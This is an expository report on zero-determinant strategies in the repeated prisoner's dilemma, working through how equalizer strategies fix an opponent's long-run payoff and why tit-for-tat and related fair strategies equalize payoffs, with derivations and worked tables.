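# Equalizer and fair zero-determinant strategies: when one player can fix payoffs alone, and why most games do not allow it

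## Repeated games and what it means to enforce a payoff

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, knowing what happened before. A player's long-run payoff normally depends on everyone's choices, but in some repeated games one player can fix part of the result alone. An *equalizer* is a strategy that fixes the opponent's long-run payoff at one number, whatever the opponent does. A *fair strategy* makes the two players' long-run payoffs equal, whatever the opponent does. Interest in both grew after Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, derived them for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which researchers had by then studied for some sixty years. Whether a game allows such control depends on the payoffs of a single round, and most games do not allow it.

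Throughout, X is the focal player, who tries to control payoffs. The opponent, Y, may play in any way.

### The stage game

The *stage game* is the single round that the players repeat. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's pick, and the pair of actions determines what both receive. In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs are these, with X's first:

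| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual payoffs are R = 3 for the reward of mutual cooperation, S = 0 for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone, T = 5 for the temptation to defect alone, and P = 1 for the punishment of mutual defection. Other numbers would work as long as T > R > P > S. If Y cooperates, X gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Y defects, X gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So each player does better to defect whatever the other does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

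Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that payoffs measure how desirable an outcome is overall. If X would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, X's payoff of 5 for doing so should be lower, and the game may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. This matters for fair strategies because calling two players' payoffs "equal" requires a common scale, such as money or points, whereas X can fix Y's payoff knowing only how Y values each outcome.

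A player can also use a *mixed action*, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities within one round. Suppose X cooperates with probability p. Then Y expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. The difference, 1 + p, is positive for every p, so X cannot make Y's payoff independent of Y's action in a single round of this game. If X can do this at all, X must let later actions depend on earlier ones.

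### Repetition, and two ways to count payoffs

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that John Nash, in comments he sent them, distinguished a game with a set number of rounds from one that goes on indefinitely. He also noted that a fixed chance of ending after each round is equivalent to a fixed rate of interest on payoffs. A known last round gives players a reason to defect in it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. That gives them a reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. The games considered here have no known last round.

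After each round, both players see the two actions played, but not the probabilities used to choose them. A *strategy* specifies the mixed action to use next for every possible history of play.

There are two standard ways to turn an endless stream of payoffs into one number. In the *undiscounted* game a player's payoff is the long-run average: add up the first n rounds, divide by n, and let n grow. In the *discounted* game later rounds count for less. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, and with u(t) for what X receives in round t (counting from zero), X's payoff is

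$$\pi_X = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\,u(t),$$

and Y's payoff π_Y is the same sum over Y's receipts. One can read δ as the weight of the next round relative to this one or as the probability that another round follows, the reading in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017). On the second reading the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.8 means five rounds. The factor 1 − δ in front keeps the result in the units of a single round: a player who receives 3 every time has a payoff of 3 for any δ.

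Two players can have equal long-run averages but different discounted payoffs. If X plays tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying Y's previous action) and Y always defects, X gets 0 and Y gets 5 in round zero, and both get 1 in every later round. The long-run average is 1 for each, because a single round doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. With δ = 0.8, X gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and Y gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Whenever a long-run average exists, discounted payoffs approach it as δ approaches 1, so the gap between X and Y closes.

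If Y can play any strategy, a long-run average payoff may not exist. For example, if X always cooperates while Y cooperates for one round, defects for ten, cooperates for a hundred, defects for a thousand and so on, Y's running average keeps swinging between about 3.2 and 4.8. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, show that the running average of the quantity X controls still converges, even when the players' separate averages do not. If X plays a fair strategy, for instance, both players' averages might never converge, but the difference between them shrinks to zero.

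### Memory-one strategies

Most strategies in this literature use very little of the history. A *memory-one strategy* depends only on the last round. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so four numbers describe the strategy: X's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, in that order. The first letter is X's action and the second is Y's.

Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). X cooperates for certain after CC and DC, when Y has just cooperated, and defects after CD and DD, when Y has just defected. A player using (1, 1, 0, 0) repeats their own last action regardless of what Y did. We will use this strategy as the baseline for measuring others. Always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0). "Grim", (1, 0, 0, 0), means cooperating until anyone defects and then never again.

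Y's strategies are written with Y's own action first, so the outcome that X calls CD is DC to Y. The four numbers don't specify the opening move, which needs a fifth. In a discounted game the fifth number always matters, because the first round carries weight. In an undiscounted game it often has no effect on the average payoffs, but it does when both players use tit-for-tat. If both open with C, they get 3 each per round, and if both open with D, they get 1 each. If one opens with C and the other with D, each alternates between 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5.

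### What "enforce" means

Take some quantity that depends on the outcome of a round, and call it φ. X *enforces* φ = 0 with a given strategy if the long-run expected value of φ is zero against every strategy Y could use. This is in substance the definition that Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, give for discounted games, and it carries over to the undiscounted case. The two quantities that matter most here are Y's payoff minus a target K, and X's payoff minus Y's. With K = 2 they come out as follows:

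| Outcome (X, Y) | Y's payoff − 2 | X's payoff − Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +1 | 0 |
| CD | +3 | −5 |
| DC | −2 | +5 |
| DD | −1 | 0 |

To hold Y's payoff at 2, X has to make the numbers in the middle column average to zero. To make the two players' payoffs equal, X has to do the same for the right-hand column, which means making CD and DC equally frequent.

To enforce a payoff of 2 for Y, X needs one strategy, chosen in advance, that gives Y 2 whatever strategy Y uses. This is harder than hitting the target when X already knows how Y will behave. If Y always defects, X can cooperate with probability 1/4 in each round, and Y gets 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X can cooperate with probability 2/3, and Y gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. But each of these strategies fails against the other opponent. Cooperating with probability 1/4 gives an unconditional cooperator 0.75, and cooperating with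 probability 2/3 gives an unconditional defector about 3.67.

"Every" also covers opponents who watch and react, which is a stronger requirement than it may seem. Dimou and McAvoy give an example in which φ is +1 when the two players' actions match and −1 when they differ. X tosses a fair coin in the first round to choose an action and then repeats that action forever. If Y fixes a sequence of actions beforehand, the expected value of φ is zero, because X is as likely to match each action as to mismatch it. But if Y tosses a coin in the first round and then copies X's action from then on, the expected value of φ is δ, which is close to 1 in a long game. So X's strategy guarantees an expected value of zero only against opponents who don't react to what X does.

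Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory does not help Y escape when X's strategy is memory-one, meaning that X's next action depends only on the last round. Anything older that Y remembers then carries no further information about what X will do next. Averaging Y's choices over that older history gives a memory-one strategy for Y with the same expected payoffs against X. From X's side, they write, the longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator". They also showed that Y gains nothing by switching strategies, even from move to move.

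Knowing X's exact strategy does not help Y escape enforcement. That knowledge could only help Y choose among Y's own strategies, and the definition already covers all of them. Y still cannot know the outcome of X's next random draw, because both players move at once. Since the draws are random, enforcement applies to expected values. In a game that lasts five rounds on average, the payoffs from a single play can differ widely from those values.

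### How this differs from equilibrium

Most of the theory of repeated games is about equilibria rather than enforced payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Repetition adds many more. If X and Y both play Grim and open with C, each gets 3. If Y instead defects from the start, Y gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a payoff of 5 − 4δ. This is below 3 when δ exceeds 1/2, so patient players have no reason to deviate.

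X's strategy gives Y a reason to cooperate, and Y gets 3 as long as both players follow their equilibrium strategies. But X has not enforced that payoff, because a Y who is spiteful, confused or curious can still defect. With δ = 0.8, a Y who defects throughout gets 1.8, and X gets 0.8.

The *folk theorem* generalizes the Grim example. It starts from each player's *minimax* value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because X can limit Y to at most 1 by always defecting. This caps Y's payoff but does not enforce a value, since Y can still get 0 by cooperating. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) presents a version in which any combination of payoffs that the players can reach together, and that gives each of them more than their minimax value, is the outcome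 of some Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In the proof, everyone follows a plan that yields the desired payoffs, and if someone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minimax value forever.

The theorem allows many outcomes. For example, the players could alternate between CC and CD, for long-run averages of 1.5 for X and 4 for Y, or they could do the same with their roles swapped. Y's equilibrium payoff can lie anywhere between 1 and about 4.33. The theorem doesn't establish which of the payoffs that the players can sustain together could be imposed by one player alone.

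Some economists accordingly saw little new in Press and Dyson's strategies, since a player with a credible threat could already steer a rational opponent to a specific pair of payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues answer that the folk theorem assumes an opponent who wants to maximize their own payoff, whereas an enforced relation holds whatever Y wants. This seems right, and it is the reason to study enforcement separately. But Press and Dyson showed that in the undiscounted game X can pin Y's payoff only at values from 1 to 3, so one player acting alone cannot enforce much of what the folk theorem allows.

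### Two relations, and a misleading name

The rest of this report concerns two kinds of strategy. An equalizer enforces π_Y = K, meaning that Y gets K. A fair strategy enforces π_X = π_Y, meaning that X and Y get the same payoff.

An equalizer strategy gives Y the same average payoff, K, whatever Y does. Despite its name, it does not make the two players' payoffs equal, and X's own payoff can vary a great deal depending on how Y plays. Suppose X enforces K = 2 in the undiscounted game. If Y always cooperates, Y can average 2 only if X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, so X averages 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 5, or about 3.67. If Y always defects, X must cooperate in a quarter of the rounds to keep Y's average at 2, and X averages only 0.75.

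If X plays a fair strategy, both players get the same average payoff, but Y can still affect how high it is. Tit-for-tat is fair in the undiscounted game because a player who copies the opponent's last action can never be ahead or behind in total payoff by more than the difference from a single round. Against tit-for-tat, both players average 3 if Y always cooperates and 1 if Y always defects.

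## The equalizer strategy in the prisoner's dilemma

The name "equalizer" makes more sense in its original setting, where Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) compared X's opponents with one another in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Against an equalizer, an opponent who always cooperates earns the same as one who always defects or follows some elaborate plan, so all the prisoners get equal pay. The *American Mathematical Monthly* published the argument the same year in a three-page paper, *Equal pay for all prisoners*.

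Boerlijst and colleagues remark near the end of their article that a crude equalizer is easy to build. X cooperates until Y's average payoff so far is above the target, then defects until it is below the target, and repeats. Suppose the target is 2. Y gets 3 or 5 whenever X cooperates, and 0 or 1 whenever X defects, so X can always push Y's average back towards 2. Y affects only how fast it moves. But X has to keep a record of everything Y has received since the start. They prove that X can do without this record by using a memory-one strategy, with four fixed probabilities, that gives every opponent the same long-run average.

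Fourteen years later Press and Dyson arrived at the same strategies by accident. In an essay for Inference (2021), Press dates the discovery to 2011 and calls it "very minor". He gave a fuller account in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. Press had written a program to search for pairs of memory-one strategies where either player would do worse by switching. It kept crashing, each time at a different pair, and the crash points all lay on a plane. The program relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score. At those points the strategy had no effect, because the other player was using an equalizer. Press showed this to Dyson, who emailed back a general set of equations a day later.

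The equations covered much more than equalizers. They described every memory-one strategy of a type that Press and Dyson named *zero-determinant* (ZD), each of which enforces some relation of the form

$$\alpha\,\pi_X+\beta\,\pi_Y+\gamma=0.$$

An equalizer has α = 0, so only Y's payoff appears. A fair strategy has β = −α and γ = 0. Another choice of α, β and γ gives *extortion*, in which X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of Y's. Press and Dyson wrote that they knew of no earlier recognition of ZD strategies. Nowak and Sigmund, commenting on Edge, said they had known how to fix an opponent's payoff but had missed the wider class.

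### Why switching has to balance

The mechanism depends on the fact that, over a long game, X switches into cooperation as often as out of it. The two kinds of switch alternate, since X can't stop cooperating twice without starting again in between, so their counts over any stretch of play differ by at most one. This is true of any strategy against any opponent.

It becomes useful when X plays a memory-one strategy, because then X's four numbers determine how likely a switch is after each outcome. Call them p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, with X's action first as before. After CC, X switches out of cooperation with probability 1 − p_CC, and after CD with probability 1 − p_CD. After DC and DD, X switches into cooperation with probabilities p_DC and p_DD. If v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, the balance is

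$$(1-p_{CC})\,v_{CC}+(1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD}=p_{DC}\,v_{DC}+p_{DD}\,v_{DD}.$$

This equation is *Akin's lemma*. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), which extends the lemma to players who remember several rounds, says Akin described it first. But Akin credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), whose proof follows a proof from 1997.

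The proof takes a few lines. Let c(t) be the probability that X cooperates in round t. Now compare X's strategy with (1, 1, 0, 0), the strategy of always repeating one's own last action. The *departures* from repeating are

$$(p_{CC}-1,\;\; p_{CD}-1,\;\; p_{DC},\;\; p_{DD}).$$

The expected departure in round t is c(t + 1) − c(t), the change in X's probability of cooperating. Adding these changes over rounds 1 to n cancels the intermediate terms and leaves c(n + 1) − c(1), which always lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by n gives an average that tends to zero as n grows, so the long-run average departure is zero however Y plays.

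Every memory-one strategy forces one equation on the frequencies of the four outcomes, except the strategy of always repeating one's own last action. That strategy never departs from repetition, so the lemma gives no equation. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists the equations for the deterministic strategies. Tit-for-tat makes CD and DC equally frequent. Grim makes the long-run frequency of CD zero. "Win-stay, lose-shift", (1, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates when the two players' last actions matched, makes CD and DD equally frequent.

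Most of these equations have no interesting meaning in terms of payoffs. X gets an equalizer by choosing the four departures so that the equation is about Y's payoff. For a target K, X sets each departure to

$$-\frac{\text{Y's payoff}-K}{W},$$

where W is a positive scale. The average departure has to be zero, so the average of Y's payoff minus K has to be zero too. The minus sign means that X becomes less willing to cooperate after rounds in which Y did well. Written out, the strategy is

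$$p_{CC}=1-\frac{R-K}{W},\quad p_{CD}=1-\frac{T-K}{W},\quad p_{DC}=\frac{K-S}{W},\quad p_{DD}=\frac{K-P}{W}.$$

W has to be large enough for all four numbers to be probabilities. Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, uses the smallest W that works, which is the largest gap between K and any of Y's four possible payoffs.

### Holding Y at 2

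With the usual payoffs and K = 2, Y's payoffs differ from the target by 1, 3, 2 and 1, so W = 3.

| Outcome (X, Y) | Y's payoff − 2 | Departure from repeating | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| CD | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | −2 | +2/3 | 2/3 |
| DD | −1 | +1/3 | 1/3 |

The strategy is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). If Y always defects, only CD and DD occur. X never cooperates after CD and cooperates with probability 1/3 after DD, so the long-run frequency c of X's cooperation satisfies c = (1 − c)/3, which gives c = 1/4. If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur, and X cooperates with probability 2/3 after either one. These are the same two rates that held Y's payoff at 2 in the previous section, but X no longer has to know which opponent is present, because the same strategy produces the required rate against each.

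The same calculation works for opponents who react to X:

| Y's strategy | X's long-run rate of cooperation | Y's average | X's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1/4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Always cooperate | 2/3 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Toss a fair coin each round | 3/7 | 2 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5/11 | 2 | 2.45 |

X's average varies by a factor of almost five, from 0.75 to 3.67. These are the lowest and highest averages X could get while Y averages 2, so X's strategy gives X no protection beyond what the payoff table already implies. Against tit-for-tat, X gets exactly 2, because tit-for-tat makes the two players' payoffs equal and X's strategy fixes Y's at 2.

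Y can't gain overall by defecting, even though defecting pays more in every single round. The proof of Akin's lemma explains why. Y's expected total so far, minus 2 for each round played, plus 3 times the probability that X cooperates in the next round, is the same after every round. So each point that Y gains over the target lowers X's probability of cooperating next by 1/3. If X cooperates, Y gets 5 by defecting rather than 3, but X's probability of cooperating next is then 0 rather than 2/3, and the loss of 2/3 × 3 = 2 cancels the gain. If X defects, Y gains 1 by defecting too, but X's probability is then 1/3 rather than 2/3, and the loss of 1/3 × 3 = 1 cancels that gain as well.

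### The values X can choose

The departure from repeating is zero or negative after X has cooperated, since the probability of cooperating cannot exceed 1, and zero or positive after X has defected. For an equalizer, Y's payoff must therefore be at least K in both outcomes where X cooperates and at most K in both outcomes where X defects. Y gets R = 3 or T = 5 when X cooperates and S = 0 or P = 1 when X defects, so K can be anything from P to R, or 1 to 3. No strategy for X could fix Y's payoff outside this range, because Y gets at most 3 by always cooperating and at least 1 by always defecting.

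With the smallest possible W, some equalizers for this game are:

| Target K | W | X's strategy (after CC, CD, DC, DD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (1/2, 0, 1/4, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | (4/5, 0, 1, 3/5) |
| 3 | 3 | (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) |

Press and Dyson give a formula that makes the range easy to see. Under any equalizer in the prisoner's dilemma, Y's payoff is

$$\pi_Y=\frac{(1-p_{CC})\,P+p_{DD}\,R}{(1-p_{CC})+p_{DD}}.$$

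This is a weighted average of the mutual-defection and mutual-cooperation payoffs. The weights are X's probabilities of defecting after CC and of cooperating after DD, respectively. In the example both are 1/3, so Y gets the midpoint of 1 and 3. X's choice of these two probabilities determines the other two.

X can also enforce the same K with a larger W. Doubling W to 6 in the example halves X's probability of changing action after each outcome and gives (5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6). This is the same as tossing a coin after each round to decide whether to follow the original strategy or repeat the last action. Y still averages 2. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that X can make its runs of cooperation and defection as long as it likes by raising W. An equalizer has only two free choices, K and W, whereas a memory-one strategy has four, so a memory-one strategy picked at random will almost never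 be an equalizer.

Equalizers are simpler in the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Here X can ignore X's own last action. Let X cooperate with probability p after Y cooperates and q after Y defects. If Y cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, X cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)y, and Y's average is

$$b\,[\,q+(p-q)\,y\,]-c\,y=bq+[\,b(p-q)-c\,]\,y.$$

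When p − q = c/b, the condition that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give, the last term is zero and Y averages bq however often Y cooperates. Cooperating lowers Y's payoff by c now but makes X more likely to cooperate in the next round by c/b, which raises Y's expected payoff in that round by b × c/b = c. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, X could cooperate with probability 2/3 after Y cooperates and 1/3 after Y defects, and Y would average 1 per round.

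This shortcut does not work with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Y gains 2 by defecting when X cooperates but only 1 by defecting when X defects, so the penalty must also depend on X's move. Y's defection therefore lowers the probability that X cooperates next by 2/3 if X cooperated and by 1/3 if X defected.

### Where the determinant comes in

Press and Dyson didn't use the switching argument. They assumed that both players use memory-one strategies, with probabilities p₁ to p₄ for X and q₁ to q₄ for Y, each in the order CC, CD, DC, DD from that player's own point of view. The outcomes then form a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the current one. Let f₁ to f₄ be any four numbers attached to the outcomes, such as one player's payoffs. Press and Dyson showed that the long-run average of f is proportional to the determinant

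$$\det\begin{pmatrix}p_1q_1-1&p_1-1&q_1-1&f_1\\p_2q_3&p_2-1&q_3&f_2\\p_3q_2&p_3&q_2-1&f_3\\p_4q_4&p_4&q_4&f_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second column contains only X's departures from repeating. A determinant is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another, so if X makes the second column a multiple of the fourth, the average of f is zero whatever Y's probabilities are. Putting αs_X + βs_Y + γ in the fourth column, where s_X and s_Y are the two players' payoffs in a round, gives the whole family of ZD strategies.

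The elementary proof is better because counting switches avoids two problems with the determinant calculation. The calculation needs a further argument, which Press and Dyson supply, for opponents with longer memories. It also fails when the chain has more than one possible long-run pattern, as when two tit-for-tat players meet, because its formula for the average then gives zero divided by zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund got the full ZD result by including X's own payoff alongside Y's in the telescoping sum from 1997. The determinant calculation had shown that there was a larger family of strategies to look for.

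### Why X cannot fix X's own payoff

X can fix Y's average payoff but not X's own. Suppose X tries to guarantee X an average of exactly K. If Y always defects, X gets 0 or 1 in each round, so K can be at most 1. If Y always cooperates, X gets 3 or 5 in each round, so K must be at least 3. No K meets both conditions, so no strategy can provide this guarantee, however much memory it uses.

Press and Dyson reach the same conclusion for ZD strategies by algebra. For X's departures to be proportional to X's own payoff minus K, X must cooperate with probability at least 1 after CD and at most 0 after DC. Only (1, 1, 0, 0) qualifies, and it repeats X's first action forever, which leaves X's payoff entirely up to Y. The argument from Y's two constant strategies is stronger because it rules out every strategy X could use.

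The comparison also shows where X's power comes from. X's cooperation guarantees Y at least 3, and X's defection limits Y to at most 1, so X can steer Y anywhere in between. X has no pair of actions that does the same for X's own payoff, but Y does. In this game each player can fix the other's payoff and neither can fix their own. (Ueda's 2022 paper turns the need for such a pair of actions into a test for any stage game.)

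In some games, a player can control their own average payoff. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda and Tanaka, 2018) constructs a two-player game in which one player controls both players' averages at once. A player needs at least three actions to enforce two independent relations with a ZD strategy. With only C and D, every switch into one action is a switch out of the other, so X has only one independent balance condition to use and can enforce only one relation at a time.

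Ueda and Tanaka also prove that the relations enforced by any set of ZD players have a common solution, so Y cannot defeat an equalizer by enforcing a relation incompatible with it. For instance, if X sets Y's payoff to 2 while Y sets X's to 2.5, both succeed.

### A limit at every round

Everything so far concerns averages over an endless game. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, a paper from October 2026, gives a limit that applies at every round along the way. For an equalizer in the prisoner's dilemma it reads

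$$\left|\,\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Y's payoff in round }t]-K\big)\right|\le W\qquad\text{for every }n.$$

With K = 2 and W = 3, Y's expected total is between 7 and 13 after five rounds and between 1,997 and 2,003 after a thousand. After n rounds, the expected total is within 3 of 2n, so Y's expected average payoff per round is within 3/n of 2.

The limit follows from the conserved sum in the example. Y's expected total, less K per round, equals W[c(1) − c(n + 1)], and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Ueda proves a version for every ZD strategy, with any number of players and actions. For the prisoner's dilemma equalizer, the result could already be derived from Boerlijst and colleagues' 1997 proof. The last step of that proof divides the same expression by the number of rounds, and omitting the division gives Ueda's inequality.

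Ueda emphasizes that the limit does not require long-run frequencies to exist. In the paper's example, an opponent without such frequencies cooperates and defects in alternating blocks that each end at a power of 3 (rounds 2 to 3, 4 to 9, 10 to 27, 28 to 81 and so on). Ueda pairs this opponent with tit-for-tat, but it is equally instructive as Y against the equalizer above. Y's overall rate of cooperation keeps swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4, and X's expected average swings with it between roughly 1.5 and 2.9. Y's expected average still converges to 2, and Y's expected total after n rounds stays within 3 points of 2n.

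Ueda also ran a simulation with the usual payoffs, K = 2 and W = 3. Both players cooperated in the first round, after which X followed the equalizer and Y acted at random. Averaged over a million runs, Y's total stayed within 3 points of twice the number of rounds, as the theorem requires. If Y's random action is a fair coin toss, Y's expected total settles 12/7 points, or about 1.7, above twice the number of rounds. The simulation checks the formula more than it tests what is new in the theorem, because a coin-tossing opponent has regular long-run frequencies.

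A smaller W gives a tighter limit, and Ueda suggests looking for ZD strategies that minimize W. Among equalizers for this game, the smallest W is 2.5, at K = 2.5. Raising W slows an equalizer down and loosens the limit in proportion.

The limit applies to expected totals, and Y's actual total in a single play can stray much further. If Y always cooperates, the equalizer for K = 2 has X cooperate with probability 2/3 in every round, independently of the past, so Y gets 3 or 0 at random. After 10,000 rounds the standard deviation of Y's total is about 141 points, though this is only 0.014 per round, and Y's actual average converges to 2. The crude equalizer that tracks Y's running average always keeps Y's actual total within 3 points of twice the number of rounds played, but it requires X to remember how much Y has received.

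## Fair strategies and tit-for-tat

A fair strategy for X gives both players the same average payoff in the long run, whatever Y does. In the prisoner's dilemma, X must make CD, which puts Y ahead by T − S = 5 points, as frequent as DC, which puts X ahead by 5. For games with several opponents, *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) calls a strategy fair if it makes X's payoff equal to the opponents' average.

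Tit-for-tat, the best-known fair strategy, is much older than the theory of ZD strategies. Rapoport and Chammah described it in 1965, and it became famous after earning the highest average score in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which he wrote up in 1980. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) point out that Axelrod had already noticed how hard tit-for-tat is to exploit. They prove this, and for the prisoner's dilemma the proof needs only counting.

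### Why tit-for-tat is fair

Suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y has just exploited X, so the outcome was CD. X then defects until Y cooperates, and is still defecting in the round where Y first does so, which makes that outcome DC. So Y can't exploit X twice without X exploiting Y in between. Similarly, after DC, X cooperates until Y defects, and the round where Y first does so is a CD. The two outcomes therefore alternate, with any number of CC and DD rounds between them, so their counts never differ by more than one and the players' totals never differ by more than 5 points.

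Here is a short game in which X opens with cooperation:

| Round | X | Y | X's total | Y's total | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | D | C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | C | C | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| 6 | D | C | 14 | 14 | 0 |

When X plays tit-for-tat, Y leads by 5 points after any round in which Y defects and is level after any round in which Y cooperates. This is because cooperating instead of defecting always lowers a player's score by 5 points relative to the other's. If Y cooperates, X can tie the round by cooperating or win it by 5 by defecting. If Y defects, X loses the round by 5 by cooperating and ties it by defecting. Y's total lead is therefore 5 times the number of rounds in which X has cooperated, minus 5 times the number in which Y has. X cooperates first and then copies Y's previous move, so the two counts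 cancel except for X's first move and Y's last.

If tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, it can therefore never finish a game ahead of its opponent. It did well in Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring anyone it played. If X plays tit-for-tat but opens with defection, X is always either level or 5 points ahead.

The proof holds for every sequence of play, not just on average over random draws. Duersch and colleagues assume that Y knows X's rule and opening move and can therefore predict everything X will do. Even then, Y can't get more than 5 points ahead. They call a strategy "essentially unbeatable" when the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest payoff difference in a single round.

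Being unbeatable is weaker than being fair, because fairness limits X's lead as well as Y's. A fair ZD strategy is unbeatable in terms of average payoffs, as *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes, because it makes the two players' averages equal. But Grim and always defecting also belong to the class that Duersch and colleagues prove unbeatable, and neither is fair. If Y defects once against Grim and then cooperates forever, X gets 5 and Y gets 0 in every later round.

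*Tit-for-Tat Strategy as a Deformed Zero-Determinant Strategy in Repeated Games* (2020) shows that tit-for-tat gives the two players' payoffs the same probability distribution, so their variances match as well as their averages. In this game, X gets 0 and Y gets 5 in CD, and the payoffs are reversed in DC. If these outcomes are equally frequent, both players get 0 equally often and 5 equally often. In the other two outcomes, they both get 3 or both get 1. The argument uses only the equal frequencies of CD and DC, so it applies to every fair strategy in this game.

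### The other fair strategies

The switching argument from the previous section gives the same result and also gives the rest of the family. Ueda (2021) uses this argument, through Akin's lemma, in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*. Tit-for-tat's departures from repeating one's own last action are (0, −1, 1, 0). X's payoff minus Y's, in the same order of outcomes, is (0, −5, 5, 0). The departures are one fifth of the payoff difference, and since the departures average zero, the payoff difference does too.

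Any smaller positive multiple would work equally well. If the departures are q/5 times the payoff difference, X's strategy is

$$(1,\;1-q,\;q,\;0),\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

After each round, X copies Y's last action with probability q and otherwise repeats its own last action. Tit-for-tat is the case q = 1. Setting the extortion factor to 1 in Press and Dyson's formula for extortion gives the same family of strategies.

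No other memory-one strategy is fair in this game. Against a Y who always cooperates, X must in the long run stop defecting, which requires p_CC = 1. Against a Y who always defects, X must stop cooperating, which requires p_DD = 0. The balance of switches then reduces to

$$(1-p_{CD})\,v_{CD}=p_{DC}\,v_{DC}.$$

If Y chooses each move by tossing a coin, both kinds of mismatch can occur, and they are equally frequent only if 1 − p_CD and p_DC have the same value, q. This value can't be zero, because X would then repeat its opening move forever.

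A smaller q makes X slower to respond, and Y can get further ahead in the meantime. The expected gap between the two totals after any number of rounds is at most 5/q, which is the limit that Ueda proved for all ZD strategies, applied to this family:

| q | X's strategy (after CC, CD, DC, DD) | Largest expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 5 |
| 1/2 | (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | 10 |
| 1/5 | (1, 4/5, 1/5, 0) | 25 |
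| 1/100 | (1, 0.99, 0.01, 0) | 500 |

Y can get as close to this limit as they like by always defecting. If X opens with cooperation, X cooperates for 1/q rounds on average before switching to defection for good, and falls 5 points further behind Y in each of those rounds. With q = 1/100, the long-run averages are still equal, but X can finish a game of a few hundred rounds far behind Y.

Tit-for-tat is also the only member of the family whose limit holds in every play of the repeated game. For q below 1, the limit applies only to expected totals, as it does for equalizers. If q = 1/2 and Y tosses a fair coin each round, the standard deviation of the actual gap after 10,000 rounds is about 354 points.

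### Extortion and generosity

Fair strategies belong to a larger family, which Dimou and McAvoy describe with the relation

$$\pi_X-\kappa=\chi\,(\pi_Y-\kappa).$$

Here κ is a reference payoff between P and R, and χ is 1 or more. When χ = 1, κ cancels out and the two players' payoffs are equal. The extortionate strategies from the previous section have κ = P and χ above 1. A *generous* strategy has κ = R and χ above 1, so X's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is χ times Y's. As χ grows without limit, the relation becomes π_Y = κ, which is the relation an equalizer enforces.

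| X's strategy | If Y always cooperates, X and Y get | If Y always defects, X and Y get |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
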